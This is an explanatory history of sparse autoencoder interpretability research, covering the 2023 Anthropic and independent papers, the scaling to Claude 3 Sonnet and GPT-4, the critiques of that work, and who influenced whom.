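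Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". The others fired on odd subsets of LaTeX, code and other recognisable contexts, and the researchers could not find explanations that made much sense. Human ratings favoured the trained model's features, but the median automated activation score was higher for the shuffled model. The shuffled model had more single-token features, which are very easy to describe and predict. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. Claude did no better than chance at predicting which tokens the shuffled model's features would promote.

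This control strengthens the paper's case by showing that training gives the activations more structure than the text alone would, and that the features' effects on the output depend on this structure. But it also weakens the case by showing that a high activation score is poor evidence of having found something the model learned, a problem that later tests on random transformers confirmed. Bricken and colleagues put the reversed scores in an appendix, where readers who looked only at the main comparison with neurons could easily have missed them.

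### Feature splitting

The number of features for a single concept depended on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, while a dictionary with 4,096 had three and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one fires mostly on letters and another on digits. These two promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to further digits. This makes sense because the tokeniser usually merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to have another digit after it. The third feature puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text encoded in base64. Because the method needs no labels, it could find this distinction without anyone having thought to look for it.

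Other splits are harder to judge. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing splits into one that promotes words like "classifier" in machine learning text and one that promotes "subgroup" in abstract algebra. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. The model itself may have that many, because a separate feature for "the" in physics lets it predict physics nouns more sharply than it could by adding a general "the" feature to a general physics feature.

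The L1 penalty could also produce such features by itself. Suppose the model does represent "the" and physics separately, as two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Using both gives a penalty of 2. A single merged direction reconstructs the same activation with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty favours learning the merged feature if the dictionary has room for it. Bricken and colleagues recognised that the penalty might favour sparser codes of this kind, but thought at least some of the splitting occurred because the model has to make sharp predictions.

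Bricken and colleagues conjectured that similar features form tight clusters and that a small dictionary learns one broad direction for each cluster. If so, choosing the wrong size does little harm, because a small dictionary gives a coarser summary of the same features. Bricken's thesis repeats the paper's conclusion that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features. But if a dictionary can keep splitting its feature for "the" by subject, that number may depend as much on the dictionary as on the model. Sharkey and colleagues had tried to estimate the true number of features from similar experiments, but Bricken and colleagues now doubted whether the question was well posed.

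### No measure of success

The hope from May of finding the right dictionary by its total information failed on real activations. Some dictionaries that used hundreds of features per token had lower total information than sparser ones, and the measure did not generally track how interpretable the features looked. Bricken and colleagues instead read features by hand, checked how often they fired, measured reconstruction error and tested on toy models with known answers. They said they were to some extent "wandering in the dark". The lack of a reliable measure limits the paper more than its small errors do, because nobody could tell how close the main dictionary was to the best one, or whether a change in training had brought it closer.

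Nanda's replication shows that the result does not depend on Anthropic's code or its particular transformer. It used another group's one-layer model, with a different activation function, and a significant fraction of the features were again interpretable. Nanda was also surprised to find that 92% of the features drew on many neurons at once, which agrees with what Cunningham had seen in a small transformer.

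Neither study used a model with more than one layer, however. Features in a one-layer model affect its predictions almost directly, which made the model convenient but might also have made its features unusually tidy. Anthropic had only preliminary results on larger models, and Bricken and colleagues cited Cunningham's group for published evidence that the method worked on models with several layers. They expected larger models to be a hard engineering problem. They estimated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a layer of 10,000 would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might cost more than training the language model itself.

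## The case that scaling was the decisive contribution

By the end of 2023, researchers had found readable features in a one-layer transformer and in two small Pythia models. Those who give scaling the main credit think these results settled little. Companies do not deploy models of that size, and the safety concerns behind the work, such as deliberate deception, apply to far more capable ones. The method could still have failed on a large model because it needed too much compute or because large models represent things differently. On this view, the decisive step came in May 2024, when Anthropic reported training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet.

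Bricken and colleagues had partly made this argument themselves in 2023, when they called scaling one of the most important open questions. They expected much of the field's programme to depend on an engineering problem of a kind frontier laboratories know how to handle. They did not know how the ideal dictionary size or amount of data would grow with the language model, and they suspected that finding rare features might require a substantial fraction of the model's own training text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which announced their paper, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". This forecast favoured Anthropic, which is one of those laboratories, but it was published more than seven months before the result.

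Few others could have attempted the work. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Its own team held 17 of them, after hiring ten people in 2023. The Sonnet paper has 26 authors, whereas three main researchers had done most of the independent work on Pythia. Sonnet is also proprietary, so only Anthropic could record its activations.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

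In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the version of Sonnet that customers were then using. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute. They also believed that large models often spread one feature over several layers. An autoencoder trained on a single MLP layer would capture only part of such a feature. The residual stream adds up the output of all earlier layers, though it still lacks any part that later layers contribute.

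Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the independent work on Pythia, had joined Anthropic by then. He tested whether moving from MLP neurons to the residual stream would work for Sonnet. The independent group's dictionaries had also done better on the residual stream than on MLP neurons.

The team trained three dictionaries. It counted a direction as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens.

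| Directions in the dictionary | Share dead | Live directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many directions as the middle one but only a little over four times as many live ones. In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 directions were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

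The autoencoder was still the plain one-pass kind with an L1 penalty, but Anthropic had changed how it trained it. In Anthropic's view the most important change was to drop the rule that every direction must have length one. The new loss instead multiplies each coefficient by the length of its direction:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁|d₁| + a₂|d₂| + … + aₙ|dₙ|)

Halving a coefficient and doubling the length of its direction vector now leaves the penalty unchanged. The team also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. With the 2023 recipe, very large dictionaries had often ended up with a higher loss, many dead features or many near-duplicates. In April the team reported that fewer than 1% of features died under the new recipe, so it had stopped restarting dead features. The problem of dead features came back at scale the next month, in the dictionaries trained on Sonnet.

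Much of the remaining work was ordinary large-scale engineering. The team split each autoencoder across several accelerator cards, shuffled very large sets of stored activations, and built software to run many interdependent jobs on a cluster. It also had to build displays for millions of features, because checking a dictionary requires seeing what activates its directions. *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the researchers, also says that the mathematics stays simple as models grow and that the engineering is the hard part.

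### Planning the largest run

The team did not have enough compute to find good settings for 34 million directions by trial and error. The computation required depends mostly on the number of directions and the number of training steps, and is proportional to their product. With a fixed compute budget, doubling the number of directions therefore halves the number of steps possible.

Anthropic used scaling laws to choose the number of directions and the number of training steps, as laboratories already did when planning the training of language models. It first reported the method in April, for a four-layer transformer. Researchers train many smaller autoencoders with different combinations of the two settings and record which combination gives the lowest loss for each computing budget. On Sonnet, the lowest loss and the best value of each setting all approximately followed power laws in the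 amount of computation. Power laws are straight lines on logarithmic scales, so the team could extend them to budgets it had not tried.

Templeton and colleagues found that as computation increases, the best number of directions grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. If, to use made-up exponents, the number of directions grew as the 0.6 power of computation and the number of steps as the 0.4 power, ten times the computation should go into about 4 times as many directions and 2.5 times as many steps. The team used the same kind of trend to choose the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

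This answered part of Bricken and colleagues' question, but only for the training loss. Templeton and colleagues had no reliable measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the loss, because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. They had little confidence that it was the best measure. Researchers cannot tell from the predicted fall in loss how many more meaningful features a bigger budget will produce.

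### What the larger model added

The best-known feature, from the largest dictionary, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To measure how specific such features are, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 activations of each from 0 (irrelevant text) to 3 (text that cleanly fits the feature's description). Strong activations fitted the description well, while weaker ones included text about other bridges and tourist attractions.

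They then tested whether the feature affects what the model writes. If a is the feature's coefficient on a token, d its direction and c the value the researchers want, the edited activation is

x′ = x + (c − a)d

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The researchers made the change at every token. When they set c to ten times the highest value they had observed, Claude began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interesting effects usually required values above the observed range, perhaps because related features normally act together and the researchers changed only one. At around 100 times the observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense.

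Bricken and colleagues had already changed a feature to make their small model write Arabic script, but a production model offered more complicated features to test. One responds to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme programs, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to typing errors in English prose. When the researchers raised it on correct code, Claude invented an error message. When they made it strongly negative on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the program would have had without the bug. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. A one-layer transformer probably doesn't represent concepts like these, so nobody could have used one to find out whether the method would isolate them.

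The three dictionaries also gave some idea of what a larger one would contain. The team looked for features for individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name appears in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For a dictionary with 12 million live features, that threshold is roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens will need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

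Coverage was still poor. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set. Finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training Sonnet had, a worry Sharkey and colleagues had already raised in December 2022. The experiment still showed that the method could find useful features in a production model with a manageable amount of computation.

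### Other laboratories

If scaling was decisive, it matters whether anyone else would have done it. On 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* announced a dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4. OpenAI could hardly have started a project of that size after Anthropic's paper came out.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI scaled the method. Instead of using an L1 penalty, OpenAI's autoencoder keeps only the k largest coefficients on each token and sets the rest to zero, an idea taken from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey. This lets researchers set the sparsity directly rather than search for the right penalty weight λ, and it avoids shrinkage. On GPT-2 Small, it gave more accurate reconstructions than the L1 version at the same sparsity, and the gap widened as dictionaries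 grew.

OpenAI's team also had far fewer dead directions. It started each encoder row parallel to the matching decoder direction, and added a second training goal that used dead directions to rebuild whatever the live ones had missed. Only 7% of the 16 million directions were dead, so OpenAI's dictionary had about 15 million live ones, more than Anthropic's largest dictionary had. The team trained the autoencoder on 40 billion tokens and had to divide it into 512 parts. Its optimised code ran up to ten times faster than a simple version would have at that size.

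Gao and colleagues were not satisfied with Anthropic's way of planning runs. A larger dictionary has more ways to match an activation, so a lower error may not mean that its directions are better. They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the dictionary's size to the power of 0.65, so a dictionary ten times larger needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. They did not have enough compute to train the dictionary of 16 million directions to that point. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

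Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on Bricken and colleagues' measure of the share recovered, but the baseline is easy to beat here too, because removing the residual stream ruins the model. By the measure Gao and colleagues used instead, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place was only as good as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI thought that covering all the concepts in such a model might take billions or trillions of features.

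OpenAI's result makes Anthropic's May paper look replaceable, because a similar result would have appeared within weeks without it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's earlier work was replaceable. Gao and colleagues used Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder as their baseline, followed the scaling method Anthropic published in April, and based their remedy for dead features partly on one of Anthropic's. They treat the parallel starting directions, which Anthropic also described in April, as a concurrent discovery. The scaling argument therefore supports crediting large laboratories more strongly than it supports crediting Anthropic in particular.

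Google DeepMind made a different contribution in August 2024 with *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues), which released autoencoders for every layer of two open models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of a third with 27 billion. These models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, but anyone could download both the models and the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues said the high cost of training a full set had limited research outside industry. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a second release in 2025 covered the whole Gemma 3 family, again up to 27 billion parameters.

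The large laboratories soon lost their advantage in scale. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the start-up Goodfire, describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. This was possible partly because open models had grown so large, so it is little evidence of what outsiders could have done in early 2024.

### The old method, made wider

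Robert Huben, a co-author of the independent Pythia paper, was glad that the method worked on a production model but wrote in *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* that, except for its width, the architecture was almost the same as the one both teams had used eight months earlier. Huben's group had mostly used two directions per dimension, and the main 2023 Anthropic dictionary had eight per neuron. Huben estimated that even the smallest Sonnet dictionary had at least 30 per dimension.

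Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the research group Palisade, described the algorithmic improvements as minimal. A commenter on *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* thought the old technique had worked well on a larger model but still had all its old problems. Another compared the task to the human genome project, which was too expensive for individual researchers.

These descriptions fit the scaling view quite well, since its supporters do not claim that Anthropic invented a new method. The extra width was also a large practical change. If Sonnet's residual stream has about 12,000 numbers, as Huben guesses, the largest autoencoder would have had around 800 billion weights. Even if the stream were a quarter as wide, the autoencoder would have had 200 billion, ten times as many as the example that Bricken and colleagues feared might cost more to train than the language model. Huben is right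 about the architecture, but the comparison leaves out the changes in training that very large dictionaries needed.

Huben's more serious doubt was whether the method can find a feature specified in advance. A safety researcher may need the feature for one particular kind of deception, and millions of other features would not replace it. Anthropic had listed 22 features from its smallest dictionary as possibly relevant to safety. Huben looked for related features among those listed from the largest dictionary and found counterparts for seven of the 22.

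This test is weak because Anthropic listed only a selection of features, so a feature missing from the list could still be in the dictionary. The London boroughs are better evidence for Huben's concern, because the researchers chose the concepts first and then searched for them. The link with frequency suggests that a dictionary mostly misses rare concepts, which makes the failures less arbitrary than Huben feared. But if the dangerous behaviour is rare, a dictionary may still miss it.

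Huben also objected to naming features after their strongest examples. Huben estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that at least 90% of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations were weak, and that the typical one was irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scale. Templeton and colleagues had partly answered this in advance by noting that the strongest activations affect the model most, and that setting very weak ones to zero can make features more specific without adding much error. That answer works well for steering, where researchers choose the strength themselves, but less well for an alarm that should go off whenever a feature is active, because a high threshold will miss real cases and a low one will cause false alarms.

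### The charge of overselling

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders 16 days before it came out. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper judged that the paper had fulfilled three of them. Every prediction Casper had given a probability above 50% came true, and none below 50% did.

Casper nevertheless concluded that the paper had fallen short of expectations, with a score of −0.74. Under Casper's rule, a fulfilled prediction with probability p earns 1 − p points and an unfulfilled one loses p, so the score is the number fulfilled minus the sum of the probabilities. Casper counted three fulfilled predictions, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which is the number of successes Casper expected. By this measure, the paper fell short by less than one prediction.

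Casper praised the experiments but thought that Anthropic had relied on hand-picked demonstrations and overstated what they showed, for example by saying that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models". This criticism does not depend on the score. Casper wanted Anthropic to choose a practical task in advance, such as removing a particular harmful behaviour, and show that using the features worked as well as existing methods. Without such tests, Casper was beginning to suspect that the work served Anthropic's reputation for safety more than safety itself. Casper also blamed Anthropic's publicity for encouraging others to say that interpretability was solved, as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British and American governments. Commenters replied that the firm was responsible for its own false statements and that Anthropic's researchers had been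 open about the method's limits.

In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues made one comparison between steering with features and steering without a dictionary. They took seven cases in which steering with a feature had already worked. For each, they subtracted the average activation on one or two contrary examples from the average on one or two examples of the concept, and steered with the difference. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in the other five. Both the choice of cases and the small number of examples favoured the features. The researchers acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

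One commenter on Casper's post defended Anthropic's priorities by pointing out that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but not the scaling experiment. This is a good reason for a well-funded laboratory to have tried scaling first, but it does not excuse omitting a fair comparison on Sonnet, which only Anthropic could have run.

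## How far the two 2023 papers found the same thing

Templeton and colleagues credit two 2023 papers together with showing that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from transformers, one published by an independent group in September and the other by Anthropic in October. If both papers reported the same discovery, either would have been enough to establish it, but if they reported different discoveries, neither team's work reduces the credit due to the other.

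Huben compared the two papers in October 2023 and called the overlap a form of replication. Anthropic had not checked the comparison, and Huben was least sure of the part on how each team judged its success. The table uses most of Huben's headings, and its details were checked against both papers.

| | Independent paper, September 2023 | Anthropic paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Mainly the residual stream | MLP layer, after the ReLU |
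| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Purpose-built transformer with 1 layer |
| Parameters outside the vocabulary tables | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 (Huben's estimate) |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Biases | Encoder offsets only | Encoder offsets, plus a constant shared by input and output |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million vectors, usually in 1 to 3 passes | 8 billion vectors, without repeats |
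| Dead features | No treatment | Restarts at four points in training |
| Tests of interpretability | Automated scores against four other kinds of direction; case studies | Blind human ratings; two automated scores; a shuffled model as control; case studies |
| Causal tests | Removing features; swapping them between sentences; tracing causes across layers | Removing features; holding one at a high value while the model writes |

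*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* gives 10 million training tokens for the independent paper, which is within the range that paper reports. It also says that the group used GPT-3.5 for its automated scores, but GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 only made the predictions. More importantly, Huben's list leaves out some of the best evidence on both sides, including the comparison with PCA and ICA, the shuffled model, and the matching of features across two transformers.

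### Why the differences matter

The method worked both on the residual stream, which accumulates the output of many layers, and on a single MLP layer. Huben reports that Smith had also applied it successfully to the output of attention blocks. So the result was not specific to one part of the network.

However, training autoencoders on an MLP layer has a drawback, which Nanda noticed only after doing it (*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, 2023). In Anthropic's model, a matrix maps the layer's 512 activations to the 128 dimensions of the residual stream, so the activations can vary along three quarters of their dimensions without affecting anything later in the model. An autoencoder that has to reconstruct all 512 activations uses some of its capacity on this irrelevant variation.

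The site also affects how useful the extra constant is. MLP activations are never negative after a ReLU, so their average is well above zero. Without a constant, the dictionary has to use some of its directions to rebuild that average.

The amount of data probably matters most for rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would appear 5 to 50 times in a single pass through the independent group's data and about 8,000 times in Anthropic's. The independent group could therefore show that the method finds common features, but it had little chance of finding many rare ones, however large its dictionary.

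Even the automated scores are not directly comparable, so a higher score in one paper than in the other would be little evidence that its dictionary was better. Cunningham and colleagues scored features on a mixture of strongly activating and random text fragments. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that, for a sparse feature, such a mixture mostly tests whether a description can be used to distinguish large activations from zero. They instead took examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which is a harder test.

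### One direction or two

The teams also disagreed about whether the direction that detects a feature should be the same as the one that rebuilds it. Cunningham and colleagues tied the two directions, partly because they expected them to be the same or very similar. They reported that tying did not hurt results on the residual stream but sometimes made them worse on MLP layers. Each team's choice therefore suited the part of the model it mainly studied.

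Huben's other reason for tying concerned experiments that remove a feature. If the encoder and decoder use different directions for the feature, subtracting the encoder's direction removes one thing from the activation and another from the reconstruction. Tying makes the two directions the same, which prevents this mismatch. Anthropic's experiments avoided it by subtracting the decoder's direction instead. Subtracting the feature's coefficient times that direction lowers the coefficient to exactly zero if the dot product of the encoder row and the decoder direction is 1. A commenter on Nanda's post observed that, in Anthropic's plot of one dictionary, these dot products were close to 1 for the ordinary features.

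Aidan Ewart, another author of the independent paper, was not convinced by the case for tying. Ewart pointed out that separate weights let an encoder calculate "feature A minus feature B", which can remove noise if the two features overlap but never occur together. The encoder in the earlier example of untied weights did this. The features had the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder row for the first was (1, −1.33), which is 2.78 times the first direction minus 2.22 times the second. Huben agreed that the question was open and thought the available measures of interpretability were too crude to settle it.

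In a replication, Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on 2 billion activations from a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card. Six of the first eight features that were not extremely rare seemed interpretable. The reconstructions recovered 92% of the loss by Anthropic's measure, although replacing the layer's activations with their average recovered 25%.

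Excluding the extremely rare features, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the two are clearly related, but training did not make them equal, although it could have. Nanda argued that they should be equal only if all the features are at right angles, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. A programming error left the decoder directions with different lengths. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the error does not distort the measurement directly, but it may have affected training.

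Later measurements partly support this explanation. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a mean similarity of 0.57 in dictionaries for text embeddings. The similarity was lower for features that closely resembled another feature, as expected if encoders reduce interference by pointing away from similar features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives another reason for the mismatch. Transformer activations cluster around one dominant average direction, and encoder rows become nearly perpendicular to it.

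Not every dictionary has such a mismatch. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that the two directions were closely aligned in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Nanda's figure comes from an MLP layer, where the independent group had already found that tying did harm, so it is weaker evidence against tying on the residual stream.

A low similarity can also mean that something has gone wrong. Suppose a model has one direction for country names and another, at right angles to it, for Denmark. Every mention of Denmark activates both at strength 1. As in the earlier example of "the" and physics, the L1 penalty is lower if a single merged direction replaces the two. An untied autoencoder can use the merged direction for Denmark and give its country feature an encoder row equal to country minus Denmark. That row gives 1 on France but 0 on Denmark, so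 the country feature misses Denmark, and its strongest examples wouldn't show the exception. The country and Denmark features both have an encoder-decoder similarity of 0.71.

This is called feature absorption. A tied autoencoder cannot do this, because its decoder would also use the country-minus-Denmark direction and would rebuild France incorrectly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024) reports that tying the weights solved the problem on artificial data, and *Broken Latents*, a follow-up, explains that absorption requires the encoder and decoder to differ.

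The subtraction Ewart saw as a way to remove noise can therefore also hide a feature. Nanda's figure of 0.5 shows that trained autoencoders use separate encoder and decoder weights, but not how much of that use is beneficial. In 2023, Anthropic's choice of separate weights was better supported for MLP layers, while the independent group had a reasonable case for its simpler design on the residual stream.

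### What each paper added to the other

Anthropic's evidence was limited to a one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues wrote that the independent paper's work on models with several layers made them more confident that their own results would carry over. That paper had also traced how features in one layer cause features in the next, which is impossible in a one-layer model.

Bricken and colleagues showed that their features were much easier to interpret than neurons, but the typical neuron in their model was so hard to interpret that other methods might have beaten it too. Cunningham and colleagues had tested that possibility by comparing their features with those from PCA and ICA, though they studied a different model and a different part of it, and their results were less convincing in the later layers.

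Anthropic's test with a shuffled model showed that automated scores like those in the independent group's main comparison can be high even when a model's learned structure is gone. The features' effects on the output were a better guide to that structure, so the independent group's experiments on names and apostrophes matter more than its average scores.

The two projects also found some of the same features. Smith had described features in the residual stream of Pythia-70M for German text and for words in titles, and Bricken and colleagues found similar ones in their MLP layer. The models differed in size and depth, and the teams used different autoencoders, so this is a broader test than Anthropic's comparison of two nearly identical transformers. But Bricken and colleagues matched these features by description, without measuring how closely their activations agreed. Both models were also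 trained on the same text collection, the Pile, which could account for some of the similarity.

Anthropic also suggested explanations for two of the independent group's findings. Smith had found many features that fired on a single token, which seemed a waste of a layer that can combine information. Bricken and colleagues found such features too, including one for the token "P" at the start of words. In larger dictionaries it split into many features for "P" in different contexts, so they concluded that the single-token feature was a rough summary of these. They also suspected that their cluster of extremely rare features might partly explain why the independent group's similarity scores had fallen into two sets, one stable across dictionaries and one close to random.

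### What later work kept

Later teams took parts from both papers. The largest dictionaries of 2024 used the residual stream. Anthropic switched to it from the MLP layer for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues used it at a point five sixths of the way through GPT-4. Gao's team wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specialised in predicting the next token. Of the two 2023 papers, the independent one was the first to use the residual stream, although Yun and colleagues had learned a dictionary for it in 2021.

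Both laboratories kept Anthropic's untied weights but, as in the other design, started with the weights tied. In the recipe Anthropic published in April 2024, the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder's directions, and the two can then diverge during training. Gao and colleagues did the same and named this as one of the two most important measures for preventing dead features. Without any such measures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died.

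The April recipe dropped the restarts that Anthropic had originally used for dead features, and OpenAI gave dead features a separate training goal instead. *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, a later note by three Anthropic researchers, described the extremely rare features as an obstacle to making dictionaries larger. It took up Nanda's observation that their encoder directions were nearly identical even though their decoder directions differed. A commenter on Nanda's post had offered a plausible explanation: these features are slowly dying, and their encoder rows all move towards the direction that fires least often. The process slows over time because training can adjust a feature only when it fires.

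The April recipe also stopped subtracting the constant before the encoder, while OpenAI's autoencoder still subtracted it. The difference is minor because, as Huben had noted, the subtraction is equivalent to changing the encoder's offsets. OpenAI made a larger change when it dropped the L1 penalty, which both 2023 papers had used.

Gao and colleagues used the autoencoder from Anthropic's 2023 paper as their baseline. They also cite the independent paper, listing it first among the works that had shown the promise of sparse autoencoders. These citations fit how later teams used the two papers. They took more of the design from Anthropic's, and both papers gave them evidence that the approach was worth trying.

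If Anthropic's paper had appeared alone, researchers would have had a detailed method but little published evidence that it worked on models with more than one layer. Smith's July posts would have provided some of that evidence, since they already described features in Pythia-70M, but they did not include the comparison with PCA and ICA or the experiment on names. Nanda's replication could not have replaced these, because it also used a one-layer model.

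If only the independent paper had appeared, more would have been missing. Nobody would have shown what happens with billions of activations, how features split as dictionaries grow, or how a shuffled model compares. Later teams would also have had to develop the untied baseline and a first treatment for dead features themselves. A reader of Huben's comparison called this multiple discovery, in which no single team is critical. That is right about the central result, because each paper independently showed that a simple autoencoder can find directions in a language model that people can describe and that change the model's output.

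## Who influenced whom

The two teams that made this discovery may not have been independent of each other. By the end of 2022, Trenton Bricken, later first author on *Towards Monosemanticity*, had commented on Conjecture's draft report and shown drafts of other work to Anthropic. The table lists the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Anthropic publishes *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken, a Harvard doctoral student, starts a research visit to Berkeley. |
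| Mid-December 2022 | Conjecture posts its report on sparse autoencoders. In the discussion below it, Tristan Hume of Anthropic writes that his team has been doing similar work. |
| January 2023 | Bricken joins Anthropic. |
| 30 April 2023 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge post slides on the work they did in January and February. |
| 24 May 2023 | Anthropic calls dictionary learning its top contender for extracting features, but finds sparse autoencoders fragile. |
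| 2 June 2023 | Cunningham and Smith post their replication of Conjecture's artificial-data experiment. |
| July 2023 | Smith and Cunningham post results on Pythia-70M. |
| 15 September 2023 | The independent group posts its paper. |
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic publishes *Towards Monosemanticity*, which uses sparse autoencoders. |
| 21 May 2024 | Anthropic publishes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with Cunningham among the authors. |

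### The common starting point

The best-documented influence is that of *Toy Models* on the independent researchers. Conjecture opened its report by citing Anthropic's recent results on superposition as the reason to look for a way to identify features. Bricken and colleagues also describe the outside work as a response to *Toy Models*. The dates fit this account, and nobody involved has suggested a different origin.

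The independent researchers took the problem from *Toy Models* but much less of the solution. Bricken and colleagues write that *Toy Models* "advocated" dictionary learning, which is too strong, because *Toy Models* listed three remedies without choosing between them. Sharkey and colleagues went back to the literature on sparse coding, starting with Olshausen and Field, and picked the autoencoder as one of the simplest and most scalable methods. They kept one of Anthropic's other remedies, building models without superposition, as a fallback.

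### Anthropic's own autoencoders

Hume's comment is the best evidence that Anthropic did not get the idea from the published report. He wrote that the team had recently been training autoencoders by gradient descent to find sparse codes for activations. The team mainly aimed to make the technique more robust and extend it to real data.

This is convincing because the team could hardly have done all its work in the few days after reading the report. It had already made artificial data, though with equally frequent, uncorrelated features. It had its own measure of how well a dictionary recovered the true features, and its own way of choosing the autoencoder's starting weights, which resembled PCA. It had also tried the method on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. On artificial data, its plots of the loss had a clear bend that might reveal the right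 settings, but it had found no such bend on real data.

Hume also wrote the comment before anyone knew how important the method would become, so there was little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's part. The contributions statement in *Towards Monosemanticity* supports the comment. According to that statement, Hume led an early version of the project before handing it over to Tom Henighan, and many of the authors tried both classic dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders on toy problems and small MNIST models.

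None of this rules out earlier contact. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in their report that they had spoken to a couple of other researchers working on the same problem, who also had not found it obvious that a simple autoencoder would recover the true features. The report does not name them. If one of them worked at Anthropic, the two groups had exchanged ideas before either published anything on the method.

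Hume's comment also gives no starting date and does not show that Anthropic had committed to autoencoders. The team's published experiments still used a classic algorithm in May 2023.

### How Bricken came to Anthropic

According to the contributions statement, Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for sparse autoencoders" as Anthropic's approach to dictionary learning, so his starting date matters. *Trenton Bricken CV* lists a residency on the interpretability team, working on superposition with sparse coding, that began in January 2023. In a March 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he accepted the host's description of a year and a half at Anthropic, which would mean he started in autumn 2022. The CV is better evidence because it gives months, and it has him at Berkeley until January.

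If Hume commented in December, Anthropic was training autoencoders before Bricken, who is said to have "initially implemented" them, had arrived. Bricken may have been helping informally before the residency began. Alternatively, the statement may refer only to the code that led to the paper, and not to the earlier toy experiments. In that case, other people at Anthropic had tried autoencoders without Bricken.

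If the report influenced Anthropic's choice of method, it most likely did so through Bricken. Conjecture thanked him for comments on the report, so he knew its contents by mid-December at the latest. He already knew Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the report and had helped supervise one of Bricken's projects in 2020. Within weeks of commenting, Bricken was at Anthropic, and at some point he began arguing for the same method.

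But Bricken had good reasons to favour autoencoders independently of Conjecture. For one study in his doctoral thesis, he, Olshausen and others trained shallow autoencoders to reconstruct images after random noise had been added. As the noise increased, fewer hidden neurons were active at a time. These networks had 10,000 hidden neurons for images of 3,072 numbers, so Bricken had already trained autoencoders that were both sparse and overcomplete. The main difference from later sparse autoencoders was that noise, rather than an L1 penalty, produced the sparsity.

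Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture tested noise as an alternative to the L1 penalty because of Bricken's study, which they cited in their report.

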